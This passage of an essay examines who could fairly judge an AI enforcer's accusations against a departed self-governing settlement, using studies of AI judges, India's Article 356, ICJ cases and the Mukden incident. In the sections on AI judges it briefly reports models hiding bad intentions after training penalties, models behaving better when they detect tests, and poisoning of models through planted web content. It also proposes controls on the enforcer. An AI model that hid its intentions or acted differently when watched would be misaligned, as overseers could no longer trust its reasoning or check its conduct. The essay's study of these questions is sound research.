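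An outside court would need some power over the enforcer to change this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar power over AI systems that have no identifiable owner, based on maritime law. When a ship has caused harm and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. By analogy, a court might seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. But someone has to carry out the arrest, and in the order that would normally be the enforcer. The idea works only if the enforcer's builders make it obey such a ruling against itself, or give someone else the power to switch it off.

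So Locke's conclusion partly holds without his view of human nature. How much it matters in practice depends on how often AI judges are biased or wrong, and there is some evidence about that.

### How AI judges have performed

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with an experiment that other researchers had done on 31 US federal judges. Participants had to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment independently varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. The opposite was true of GPT-4o and of law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

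Posner has since reported a similar contrast on another legal problem, deciding which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture he gave in April 2026, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner doubts that this makes them better judges. He compared them to law students, who also apply rules rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench.

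A rigid judge is less likely to rule against the settlement because people in the order dislike it. But it may also give no weight to the fact that 100,000 residents had no part in the alleged wrong, unless a rule requires it to. A rigid judge also needs existing rules to apply, and the first case about suffering programs would have no precedent. By the hundredth case, all 99 precedents might come from the enforcer itself, and if it followed them strictly, it would repeat its early mistakes.

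These experiments test whether a model decides like a judge, not whether it is right. Most legal disputes have no known correct answer to check a decision against. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created cases that have one by removing a negotiated term from real contracts. They described a situation in which the term would matter and asked readers to predict, from the rest of the contract, what it had been. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

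The models did better partly because most deals resemble other deals. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations about how such contracts work accounted for around two-thirds of the models' success, and inferences from the particular contract for the rest. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but their accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual. That was still higher than the accuracy of any human group.

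An exit condition about suffering programs is a very unusual term, so the 60% figure is a better guide to it than the 88% figure. Even 60% may be optimistic, because the tested contracts at least belonged to familiar types. The experiment also tested whether the judge could tell what the parties had written. It couldn't test how a judge would handle a word such as "suffer" when the parties had written it down without agreeing on exactly what it covered.

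Other studies have tested whether models give consistent answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled 500 questions from real cases, each giving the facts and the competing arguments and asking which side should win. They put each question to leading models repeatedly, with the randomness setting at zero, and the models still sometimes changed their answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that models' answers about the meaning of a legal text were also unstable when researchers varied the form of a question but kept its content as constant as possible.

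*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives an example based on a real insurance case, in which US appeals judge Kevin Newsom consulted a model about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. Depending on the prompt, a model may answer with an unqualified yes or an unqualified no, and give a tidy explanation for either. This is a danger to the settlement if the accuser writes the prompt. The accuser could choose to ask "Did the settlement run a mind that suffered?" rather than "Did the settlement run a medical simulation?", even though both could be fair descriptions of the case.

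More recent models give more consistent verdicts when asked again but remain easy to influence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested models as judges of general questions rather than legal ones. The median 2026 language model gave the same verdict 96% of the time when asked again without any change. When the researchers added a cue that lent authority to one answer, the median fell to 78%, so the cue swayed roughly one verdict in five after allowing for those that would have changed by chance. Changing the emotional tone of an answer had an even larger effect on a set of factual questions, where the median fell from 99% on repetition to 65%.

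That makes Posner and Saran's result less reassuring. A model that ignores a sympathetic defendant in one simulated appeal may still be swayed by emotion or status in other cases. In the settlement's case, the accuser is likely to have all the authority. The accusation might carry the seal of the order's government and the signatures of its leading scientists, while the defence might consist of a letter from a data centre manager.

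In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models tended to score their own writing above other texts that human readers considered equally good. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models also favour the companies that made them. Some AI systems played down controversies about their makers. But when models were used as judges to score such answers, the study found no statistically significant partiality towards the judges' own makers in the models of any of the seven companies tested.

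This suggests that a model may judge fairly but still describe evidence unreliably. The enforcer would do both, since it would summarise the evidence before ruling on it. If its summary leaves out a fault in the order's sensors, an impartial ruling on that summary won't protect the settlement. It is also easier to be fair when little is at stake, and those scores weren't used to decide whether to take over a company's data centres.

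AI arbitration of real disputes has started with much smaller matters than self-government. The University of Chicago Law School reports that the American Arbitration Association, a private dispute resolution provider, has developed an AI-driven platform. In late 2025 the association introduced its AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. A human arbitrator reviews the draft decision before making it binding. The parties choose this procedure, the loser usually pays money, and the facts concern things like late deliveries. Good results there would show that AI can process a well-documented commercial claim cheaply, but they would be weak evidence that it can recognise suffering in a program.

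### Repeated errors and unreliable reasons

Consistency becomes a disadvantage when the judge is wrong. If the enforcer misunderstands what "suffer" means, it will apply the misunderstanding to every settlement. A thousand human judges would also make mistakes, but they would make different ones, and their disagreement would show that the question was hard. The asylum lottery is unjust to the people who lose it, but the variation let researchers notice that something was wrong.

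An order could have many AI judges vote, as Finnveden and colleagues propose with copies of a single mind. Suppose each judge is wrong in 10% of cases. If three judges err independently, a majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If they are identical copies that always make the same errors, a majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single judge. If a shared flaw causes half of each judge's errors and the rest are independent, a majority of three is wrong in about 5.8% of cases, and adding more judges can't reduce this below 5%.

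Buying the judges from different companies may not help much. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models from different families converged on the same answers, and that people disagreed with one another far more than the models did. When the models are right 88% of the time, they agree mostly because their answers are good. But on a question where they have all learned the same mistaken theory from the same books, they would agree on a false finding.

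A human judge normally gives reasons, which the losing side can attack on appeal. AI judges write good reasons too, but Posner said in his lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article about AI agents that obey treaties, reviews the technical evidence on this. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, but these steps can contain misleading rationalisations. When researchers penalised models during training for openly stating bad intentions, the models learned to leave the intentions out and misbehave anyway.

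Sometimes a model can solve a problem only by actually working through the steps it writes down. The article doubts that this will keep legal reasoning honest, because a fudged premise often makes a legal conclusion easier to reach, whereas a false step in a mathematical proof usually causes trouble later.

Human judges can also hide their motives. We trust them partly because they decide similar cases similarly and don't respond to bribes or irrelevant facts. We can test an AI judge for these qualities much more thoroughly. The settlement's lawyers could replace its name in the file with that of a loyal city and run the case a thousand times. They could also remove the government's seal from the accusation and see whether the verdict changed. No human judge could hear the same case a thousand times with a fresh mind. Such testing is probably the best argument for using an AI judge, though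 it applies only if the settlement gets a copy of the judge to test. A very capable model might also detect the tests and behave better in them than in the real case.

The tests would be worthless if someone changed the judge afterwards. Bribing the enforcer may be impossible, but its maintainers can retrain it or give it new instructions. Outsiders may be able to influence it too. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that a speaker cited research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's answers by buying expired web domains for as little as $60 and filling them with misleading content. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a larger campaign, in which the Pravda network of websites and social media accounts published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives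 at least 33% of the time. An accuser could likewise fill the internet with legal commentary supporting a convenient definition of suffering.

As a precaution, the exit agreement could specify a particular version of a model as the judge, and inspectors for the settlement could check that the numbers that make up the model hadn't changed. *Treaty-Following AI* considers similar checks for states that want proof that their rivals' AI agents still follow a treaty. The agreement could also limit the judge to an approved set of documents. But a judge that never changes would keep all its faults, and its understanding of minds would be out of date after fifty years. If both sides must consent to updates, either can block an improvement that it expects to lose from.

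### Who interprets the terms

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Two states could trust each other more if each used agents that refuse to violate the treaty. Judging isn't the paper's main subject, but the agents can't obey a treaty without interpreting what it forbids.

The article treats this interpretation as "an internal compliance mechanism" that governs the agent's own behaviour and binds nobody else. For authoritative rulings, it suggests that states set up a special court or arbitral body whose decisions the agents would follow, so that their actions ultimately rest on human judgment. The court could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so the agents would have fewer unexpected situations to interpret by themselves. However, the court could drift from what the states intended, causing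 them to withdraw.

According to the article, the agents will probably lean towards their own side. A treaty term often has one reading that a neutral judge would consider best and several others that a government lawyer could defend. States may not want agents that ignore their interests when choosing between those readings. This bias might be tolerable between two states that each have such agents, because the biases would partly cancel out, but the settlement has no such agent to offset an AI enforcer's bias.

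A treaty-following agent restrains the state that uses it, while the enforcer restrains someone who has left. The order could follow the idea more closely by making the exit agreement bind the enforcer. The enforcer would still watch the settlement, but it would refuse an instruction to take over the data centres until another adjudicator had made a finding. That adjudicator would treat the enforcer's opinion of the case as evidence.

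Forethought goes further and lets an AI system decide. The paper describes two people, Ava and Ben, who want a deal that depends on the answer to a deep question, such as whether there are objective moral facts. Ava cares much more about having money if such facts exist, so Ben agrees to pay her in that case and she agrees to pay him otherwise. As arbiter, they could choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, and agree in advance on the wording of the question, the date for asking it, and the tests of fairness and rigour that the model must pass. The model would then decide for one of them or cancel the deal.

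The paper mentions that such a deal could also be about which theory of consciousness is correct, which is very close to the question in the settlement's case. Two features of the procedure would be worth copying. The parties agree on the question before either knows who will benefit from the answer, and the model is allowed to say it can't decide.

But Ava and Ben can each walk away if they don't like the proposed model, while the settlement's founders might have to accept the order's choice or give up leaving. Cancelling a bet returns both people to where they started, but an undecided case leaves someone in possession of the data centre. If the order has already sealed it, that outcome favours the order unless the agreement requires the seal to be removed. Forethought also acknowledges that monitoring and enforcement methods would be relatively untested if parties made their deals early.

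Forethought notes that the parties would also negotiate over which model and prompt to use. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties to ordinary contracts write "Choice of Model" clauses, much as they already choose which country's law applies. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a model now requires legal judgment, because models differ on what follows when someone breaks a contract. He works for a company that sells legal software, but his argument is plausible and applies strongly here, because parties who choose a judge would also be implicitly choosing a theory of consciousness.

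They could make the choice more open by testing candidate models on hypothetical cases before the settlement leaves. For example, they could ask whether a model would find a violation if a computer replayed a recording of a simulated brain under torture, or if the only evidence was a refusal to allow inspection. The settlement's founders could then see what they were agreeing to, and the order could see whether the model would ignore violations the order cared about. The answers would also provide a record to compare with later decisions.

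A more trusting approach is to leave the difficult questions to the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Forethought and finm's *[Linkpost] Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the paper, asked whether parties might write down only the general principles of a deal and trust smarter and wiser actors to interpret them fairly. This would avoid writing today's mistaken ideas about minds into the deal, but the settlement would leave without knowing what it had promised. If the wiser actor were the enforcer, the settlement would again face the kind of judge Locke objected to, unless the two sides had built the enforcer jointly.

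### India's Article 356

No AI system has ruled on whether a community may keep governing itself, but India's central government has done so more than a hundred times. Article 356 of the Indian constitution lets the central government take over a state's administration if the president is satisfied that the state's government cannot function in accordance with the constitution. This is called President's Rule. The president usually acts on the advice of the central cabinet, often after a report from the state's governor, whom the central government chooses. Parliament must approve the takeover within two months, but the same government can make the accusation, decide whether it is true and then rule the state.

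The comparison with a departed group is limited because Indian states remain part of the union. Their people vote in national elections, and an election normally restores the state's own government. The settlement's residents would have no vote in the order, so they would have less protection than the people of an Indian state.

Factly's *How many times is the President's Rule imposed so far?* counts 115 uses up to 2016, based on figures from India's home ministry, and includes a table that groups them by period.

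| Period | Uses of Article 356 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1971–1990 | 63 | 3.2 |
| 1991–1992 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 1993–2010 | 18 | 1.0 |
| 2011–2016 | 5 | 0.8 |

Some of these takeovers were probably unavoidable, because no party could form a government. Others look like what Locke would have predicted. In 1977 the Janata alliance defeated the Congress party in a national election, and the central government took over twelve states that year. Congress returned to power under Indira Gandhi in 1980, and nine states came under President's Rule. Each new government argued that state governments run by its defeated rivals had lost the people's confidence. Losing a national election isn't a failure of a state's constitutional machinery, but the central government had the power to decide whether such a failure had occurred.

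In 1983 the central government appointed a commission, chaired by the retired judge Ranjit Singh Sarkaria, to examine its relations with the states. The commission's 1988 report criticised takeovers in which the central government had dismissed a state government that still had a majority, or hadn't given other parties a chance to form a government. It recommended using Article 356 very sparingly, as a last resort, and generally only after warning the state. The commission could only make recommendations to the central government, which held the power to take over states and used it nine times in 1991 and 1992.

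The Supreme Court intervened in 1994. Five years earlier, the governor of Karnataka had reported that the state's chief minister, S. R. Bommai, had lost his majority, and the centre dismissed Bommai without letting the state assembly vote on the matter. In *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India*, nine judges set limits on the power:

- Courts may examine whether the central government had relevant evidence and acted in good faith, although they won't reweigh the evidence.
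- The state assembly should decide by a vote whether a government has a majority, and the governor's opinion is no substitute.
- The centre may suspend an assembly at once but may not dissolve it until both houses of Parliament approve the takeover.
- If a takeover is invalid, a court may restore the dismissed government and the assembly.

The Court found the dismissal in Karnataka unconstitutional. It upheld the takeovers of three other states after the destruction of a mosque at Ayodhya in 1992, because it thought their governments had acted against secularism. The central government still judged every case first, but it now had to expect a court to review its decision, and there was a known test for the most common accusation.

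Factly credits the judgment with a significant fall in the use of Article 356, but the timing makes this less clear, because most of the decline from the peak came before the judgment. Factly counts 49 uses between 1970 and 1980, which leaves roughly 15 for the rest of the 1980s, or fewer than two a year. Takeovers rose sharply in 1991 and 1992, then averaged about one a year.

Several political changes could also explain the lower rate after 1994. Most central governments between 1989 and 2014 were coalitions or minority governments, and many depended on regional parties that had good reason to dislike takeovers of states. Some also lacked a majority in the upper house of Parliament, and one of these had to give up President's Rule in Bihar in 1999 because it couldn't get the upper house's approval. President K. R. Narayanan sent takeover recommendations back to the cabinet in 1997 and again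 in 1998. The judgment probably helped lower the rate, since it gave a government's opponents a legal argument and made defeat in court a real possibility. But because all these changes happened together in one country, the totals can't show how much difference the judgment made.

A common complaint is that the courts rule too late. Bommai waited nearly five years for his judgment. Karnataka had held an election by then, and he did not get his office back. After the centre dissolved Bihar's assembly in 2005, the Supreme Court held the dissolution unconstitutional but declined to revive the assembly because a new election was already under way. The courts were faster in 2016. The Supreme Court restored Arunachal Pradesh's dismissed government after about six months. In Uttarakhand, it ordered an assembly vote about six weeks after the takeover, and the dismissed chief minister won.

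The central government has kept using the article since then. It took over Maharashtra for eleven days in 2019, when no party could form a government, and Manipur in February 2025, after the chief minister resigned during a long period of ethnic violence. The takeover of Jammu and Kashmir is more troubling because it let the centre consent on the state's behalf to a lasting change in how the state was governed. In 2019, while the state was under President's Rule, Parliament acted in place of the state legislature and approved ending the state's special constitutional status and dividing it into two territories that the centre controls more closely. The Supreme Court upheld the end of the special status in December 2023, more than four years later.

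An AI enforcer with no party to support wouldn't dismiss governments to help a party win elections, unless the people who controlled it wanted that. But the wording of Article 356 would be a poor instruction for it, because the test is whether the ruler is satisfied. A judge that applies rules literally might check only whether the order was satisfied. An exit condition would need a test that someone else can check, such as a vote in the assembly to show whether a government has a majority. No comparable test yet exists for suffering in a program.

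An enforcer could also make the problem of late review much worse, because it could replace the settlement's government and reassign its data centres in an afternoon. India's rule against dissolving an assembly before Parliament approves is a useful model. The enforcer could be allowed to seal a data centre on its own authority, as long as the settlement's council kept its powers and its records stayed intact. Anything harder to reverse would have to wait for a different judge to rule.

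## A neutral tribunal

States that distrust each other have sometimes let outsiders settle their disputes, as Britain and the United States did under the Jay Treaty of 1794. Hundreds of similar arbitrations followed. The order and the settlement could also agree on a tribunal, a panel of judges that neither side controls. But those states could look for a judge in a third country, while everyone who might judge the settlement lives either in the order or in a group that has left it.

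### Finding the judges

Two sides that can't agree whether a condition was broken may still agree on someone to decide. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) explains that choosing a judge is easier because each side only needs to know that the candidate is competent and neutral. States often chose a head of state. For example, Tsar Alexander of Russia settled a dispute between Britain and the United States over the treaty that ended the War of 1812. He had a good reason to be fair, since he would have to deal with both countries afterwards.

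If the sides can't agree on one person, each can appoint a judge and let those two choose a third, who usually has the deciding vote. If the two judges can't agree, an outsider can choose the third, as the president of the International Court of Justice did for the tribunal on the disputed Bosnian town of Brčko. The United Kingdom and the European Union avoid some of this trouble by drawing up a list of acceptable arbitrators in advance.

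The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the United Nations' permanent court for disputes between states. The UN's General Assembly and Security Council elect its 15 judges for nine-year terms. A state that has no judge of its own nationality on the Court can appoint one for its case, so each side may have one friendly vote, leaving the other judges to decide. Those judges may have sympathies too. Helfer and Slaughter's *Why States Create International Tribunals* cites a statistical study which found that ICJ judges favour the country that appointed them and countries that resemble their own in wealth and political system.

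The settlement would struggle to escape that kind of bias, since a judge from the order will usually have more in common with the accuser. A judge from another departed group would know what it is like to live under exit conditions, but her own community might be accused next. She might make violations too hard to prove, which would hurt any minds that are suffering. Or she might fear the order, which could send inspectors to her community as well. Unlike the tsar, who had to stay on good terms with two powers, a judge from a small departed group may only need to worry about one.

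The prospect of being chosen again could make this worse. If the order accuses each of 1,000 departed groups once, it takes part in 1,000 cases and each group in only one, so a judge who wants more work has a reason to please the order. Posner and Yoo think the same prospect encourages neutrality between states, because the weaker side will refuse a judge known to favour the stronger. The groups could respond by sharing records of how judges have ruled and choosing their judges jointly. Giving each judge one long, non-renewable term would also help. The agreement could exclude judges whose communities run similar programs or want to own the data centres.

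A separately built AI would have no community for the order to threaten, though it might still share the enforcer's mistakes about suffering. The departed groups would need a real say in how it was trained and tested, and it would have to run on computers the enforcer couldn't alter or switch off. Each side could run its own copy on the same evidence and compare the outputs. If the system always gave the same output for the same input, a difference would suggest that someone had tampered with a copy or the evidence. Current models don't reliably do this. If the AI sat with one human judge from each side, the two humans could overrule it if they agreed it was wrong.

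### Consent before the accusation

A tribunal also needs jurisdiction, which is the legal power to decide a particular case. States can give it to the ICJ in three ways:

- a special agreement to submit a dispute that already exists
- a treaty clause that sends future disputes about the treaty to the Court
- a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with other states that have made one. This is known as compulsory jurisdiction, although states choose whether to make the declaration.

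A special agreement would be of little use to the settlement, because an order that could act alone would have no need to sign one after making an accusation. The exit agreement should give the tribunal jurisdiction in advance and let either the accuser or the accused group start a case. It should also stop the order from withdrawing its consent when a case looks likely. The United States tried to withdraw its consent in 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it for mining Nicaragua's ports and attacking its facilities. The ICJ held the United States to its earlier promise to give six months' notice, heard the case and ruled against it in 1986, but the United States ignored the judgment.

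### Should the judges depend on the parties?

Posner and Yoo think we should expect such failures from independent judges. Posner is the law professor who later tested GPT-4o against federal judges. They call a tribunal dependent if the parties appoint it for a particular dispute. An independent tribunal is a permanent court whose judges have fixed terms and which can hear a case without new consent from the parties.

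Their argument starts from the lack of a world police force. A state that loses a case will obey only if keeping the tribunal in use is worth more to it than disobeying. Suppose that obeying costs c now, that the tribunal's continued use is worth b every year from next year, and that the state values each year at a fraction d of the year before. It should obey if

c < b × d / (1 − d)

If b is 10 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 90. The state would obey a ruling if complying meant a loss of 80, but not if it meant a loss of 100. Judges who want both sides to use them again have a reason to make rulings that both will accept. Judges with secure jobs may follow their own principles even when one side won't accept the result, so states will disobey them more often.

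As evidence, Posner and Yoo use a count of ICJ judgments from 1947 to 2003 by Ginsburg and McAdams.

| Source of jurisdiction | Loser complied | Loser did not comply | Unclassified | Compliance rate, leaving out unclassified cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| Treaty | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| Compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

The pattern fits their theory, but more than half of the cases are unclassified. The success rate for compulsory jurisdiction could be anywhere from 13%, if all of those were failures, to 80%, if all were successes. Posner and Yoo also acknowledge that states may reserve special agreements for easy disputes. In arbitration, states complied in 206 of the 220 cases with a known result (94%), but Posner and Yoo had no information on another 247.

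Posner and Yoo's most impressive example is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which began work in 1981 after the hostage crisis in Tehran. Iran and the United States each appointed three judges, and those six appointed three more. The tribunal dealt with nearly all of its roughly 3,900 claims, and awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants and about $1 billion to Iranian ones. By contrast, Posner and Yoo estimate that states fully complied with only about 5% of the judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, a permanent court.

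Helfer and Slaughter reply that compliance with the claims tribunal has a simpler explanation. The United States had moved some of Iran's frozen assets to a foreign bank with instructions to pay the tribunal's awards from them. The bank would presumably have paid just as readily if the judges had been independent.

They also point out that three of the most independent bodies in Posner and Yoo's own tables are effective: the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Posner and Yoo set the two European courts aside because Europe is a political community, somewhat like a state. They discount the WTO because they see no clear improvement over the more dependent trade panels it replaced. States fully complied with 73% of the WTO's early rulings and 54% of the older panels' rulings from 1980 to 1994, but Posner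 and Yoo consider the difference statistically insignificant.

Helfer and Slaughter list 15 other international courts, all fairly independent, that Posner and Yoo left out. So many courts are a problem for Posner and Yoo's theory, which would imply that states keep creating courts that don't serve their interests. Helfer and Slaughter also cite a study of 14 ICJ cases filed since 1987, which found full compliance in nine, partial compliance in five, and no link between compliance and special agreements. These figures don't settle the debate, because states choose which courts to create and which disputes to bring, and the figures can't show how the same case would have ended before a different kind of judge.

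Their main theoretical argument is that independent judges make promises credible. Suppose the order promises to leave the settlement alone as long as the settlement keeps the exit condition. If the judges will favour the order in a dispute, people deciding whether to leave and build ten data centres have little reason to rely on that promise. An order that wants their trust should choose judges it can't control.

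Helfer and Slaughter concede that dependent tribunals may work well between two parties, because each can threaten the other with reprisals. The settlement's case has two parties, but the settlement has almost nothing to threaten the order with. In the formula, b may be close to zero for the order, which loses little if 100,000 people never trust it again. It would lose more if every departed group stopped cooperating with inspections after the order ignored one ruling. This is a good reason to have one permanent tribunal for all departed groups instead of a new one for each dispute.

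Posner and Yoo accept that independent courts succeed inside states, where the executive carries out their judgments. The order's executive, the AI enforcer, is very capable. It could easily carry out rulings against the settlement, but a ruling for the settlement would need the enforcer to restrain itself. Governments often obey their own courts, though Posner and Yoo admit that it is "not entirely clear" why.

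### Evidence in the enforcer's hands

The judges can't assess the enforcer's suspicions without its surveillance records, and international courts have little power to make states disclose such secrets. The International Court of Justice can ask a government for a document and formally note a refusal. In its first case between two states, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, it asked Britain for some naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. But the Court did decide that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when its opponent has exclusive control of the place where something happened.

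Both sides could use that principle in the settlement's case, because the settlement controls the building and the enforcer controls the records. But it seems fair to be stricter with the enforcer, because it chose to make the accusation. The tribunal could disregard any part of a charge that rests on records it can't examine. If the records would reveal how the surveillance works, the judges could read them in private with a lawyer who represents the settlement but may not tell it what she has seen. This compromise is imperfect because the data centre's engineers may be the only people who could recognise an innocent explanation.

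The enforcer could also send the tribunal a cryptographic hash of its records every day. This is a short code computed from the data, and it would almost certainly change if the data were altered even slightly. The judges could then detect any later attempt to rewrite the records to fit a charge, without having to read all the records in the meantime. They couldn't detect data that was false from the start, so they would still need to test the enforcer's sensors.

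### Ukraine v. Russia

In February 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of genocide in the eastern Ukrainian regions of Donetsk and Luhansk and gave this as a reason for invading. Two days after the invasion began, Ukraine asked the ICJ to declare the accusation false. Both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, under which disputes about the treaty go to the Court, so Ukraine didn't need Russia to consent again.

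Ukraine also asked for provisional measures, the ICJ's term for interim measures. The Court can order these before deciding which side is right, but it must find that it appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights at stake are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. On 16 March, 18 days after Ukraine applied, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. It noted that it had no evidence to substantiate the accusation of genocide. Thirteen judges voted for the suspension, and the judges from Russia and China voted against.

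Russia had not attended the hearing. The Kremlin's spokesman said the next day that Russia could not take the order into account because both sides would have to agree to it. The war continued. The Court had decided in 2001 that its interim orders are binding, in Germany's case against the United States, which had executed a German despite such an order. According to Posner and Yoo, Iran and Iceland had also ignored earlier interim orders.

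The Court's 18 days was quick by legal standards, but an AI enforcer could take over a settlement in far less time. An exit agreement could therefore make some interim measures automatic, so that the enforcer would have to stop anything irreversible as soon as the settlement filed a case.

In February 2024, the ICJ rejected most of Russia's objections to its jurisdiction and agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk. It refused to decide whether Russia had violated the Genocide Convention by invading on the basis of a false accusation, or by recognising two breakaway republics there, because it held that the Convention doesn't cover those acts. Ukraine could therefore prove that the accusation was false and still get no ruling on the invasion. An exit agreement should let the tribunal judge both the charge and whatever the accuser does because of it.

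Thirty-three other states asked to intervene, and the International Court of Justice (2024) records that it admitted 32 of them at the preliminary stage. Other departed groups might want the right to intervene in the settlement's case, since the tribunal's definition of suffering would affect them all.

Russia then filed counter-claims accusing Ukraine of violating the Genocide Convention. Ruseishvili and Solomakha (2026) report that the Court admitted eight of them in December 2025 by 11 votes to 4. Thirteen of the judges were regular members of the Court, and Ukraine and Russia had each nominated one of the other two, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia’s Judge Ad Hoc*. Ukraine has until 7 December 2026 to respond in writing and Russia until 7 December 2027 to reply, according to ZN.UA's *Russia’s Counterclaim at the International Court of Justice*. A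 final judgment before 2028 therefore looks unlikely.

The Court has not decided whether any of the counter-claims are true. But in July 2026 a Russian diplomat told the UN Security Council that Ukraine was "a defendant in a case of genocide", according to *Ukraine repeatedly fails at International Court of Justice*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The human rights group Truth Hounds argues that Russia has turned its counter-claims into a weapon. Hearing them still has some value, because Russia now has to support with evidence an accusation that it first used to justify a war. But it can do so more than five years after it acted. An exit agreement could require the accuser to file its full case within a few weeks of imposing any restriction on a departed group, and end the restriction if the accuser missed the deadline.

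The order would have a better claim to police the settlement than Russia had to police Ukraine, because the settlement would have left under an agreed condition. But the settlement would also be much weaker than Ukraine, which had an army and could keep fighting while it waited for a judgment, even though the Court's interim order didn't protect it.

### Mukden, 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of a Japanese army stationed in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, set off an explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden (now Shenyang) and blamed Chinese soldiers. The damage was so slight that a train passed soon afterwards, but the army used this invented violation as an excuse to seize Mukden by the next day and most of Manchuria within months.

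China appealed to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, within three days of the attack. At the end of September the League's Council accepted Japan's promise to withdraw its troops once Japanese citizens were safe. In October the Council tried to set a deadline, but the vote had to be unanimous and Japan voted against it. The cabinet in Tokyo had not ordered the attack and had little control over the army, which kept advancing. An interim measure against the order could fail in the same way if the order's government agreed to stop but couldn't control the enforcer.

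The Council didn't set up a commission of inquiry until December. The British peer Lord Lytton led the commission, whose five members came from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States. They reached Tokyo on 29 February 1932. The next day, Japan's allies in Manchuria proclaimed a new state, Manchukuo, which Japan controlled.

When the commissioners reached Mukden in April, the accuser had held the site for seven months, and police made it hard for local people to talk to them. Their report, published in October 1932, found that Japan's military action on the night of the explosion was not legitimate self-defence and that Manchukuo had not come from a genuine independence movement. It did not find that Japanese officers had caused the explosion, and it allowed that some officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves.

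The commission could reject Japan's justification without determining whether China had attacked the railway, because even a real attack would not have justified seizing Mukden. A tribunal could reason the same way in the settlement's case. It might need only days to decide that one suspicious program doesn't justify taking over all ten data centres, even if deciding whether a program suffers would take years.

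The ruling came too late to help China. Japan had recognised Manchukuo in September, and when the League's Assembly adopted the commission's conclusions in February 1933, Japan cast the only vote against them and soon announced that it would leave the League. The League imposed no sanctions, and Manchukuo lasted until 1945. Manchuria was part of China and had not left it under any exit condition, so the comparison with a departed group is loose. But the case shows why an interim measure should normally restore the situation that existed before the accuser acted. If the enforcer seized all ten data centres and the tribunal then ordered both sides to leave things as they were, the enforcer would keep the data centres throughout the case and would benefit from every delay.

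### Carrying out the ruling

Judges without police have more influence if they control something the loser wants. The Iran–United States tribunal had money set aside in a bank to pay its awards. When Albania refused to pay damages for the British warships, Britain withheld Albanian gold recovered from the Nazis, and the two countries settled in 1992, more than 40 years after the judgment. The order could similarly deposit money with a group outside its control to compensate the settlement after a wrongful takeover, though compensation wouldn't give 100,000 people their self-government back.

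Under a stronger arrangement, the enforcer's software would require the tribunal's permission for a takeover. It could block the enforcer from replacing the settlement's council or reassigning its data centres without digital signatures from three of the tribunal's five judges. If the judges refused or hadn't yet decided, the takeover couldn't begin, so nobody would have to force the enforcer to reverse it. Russia and Japan needed no such permission, so the rulings against them could work only if somebody made them stop.

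The signatures would protect the settlement only as long as the order couldn't reprogram the enforcer to ignore them, so inspectors from the departed groups would need access to the enforcer, much as the enforcer's inspectors need access to the data centres. The judges would also be targets, since anyone who stole or extorted three keys could authorise a takeover. To reduce this risk, the judges could live in different communities and replace their keys regularly.

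Requiring signatures causes delay even if nobody cheats. A guilty settlement would benefit from each day the judges deliberated, and the minds in its machines could suffer the whole time. An emergency seal on one data centre, which needs no signature, would limit the harm, but the judges should have to decide within a few days whether the seal stays.

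## A joint body of both sides

A tribunal needs judges whom both sides trust, and the order and the settlement may not find any. They could instead decide the case themselves, in a joint body on which each side has seats. The settlement would vote on its own future, and its engineers could explain an odd program directly to the people judging it. But every member would be partial, so the rules would have to produce a decision even when nobody changes their mind.

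### When the votes are equal

Suppose the joint body has five members from the order and five from the settlement, and needs six votes to find a violation. After hearing the evidence about the data centre, the order's members vote to find a violation and the settlement's members vote against it. The outcome then depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if the body cannot agree.

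If deadlock means no remedy, the settlement can block any remedy by voting against it. If deadlock means the remedy goes ahead, the order can impose one by refusing to clear the settlement. As long as each side votes for its own interest, the outcome depends on the default rule for deadlock, written years earlier, and not on the evidence.

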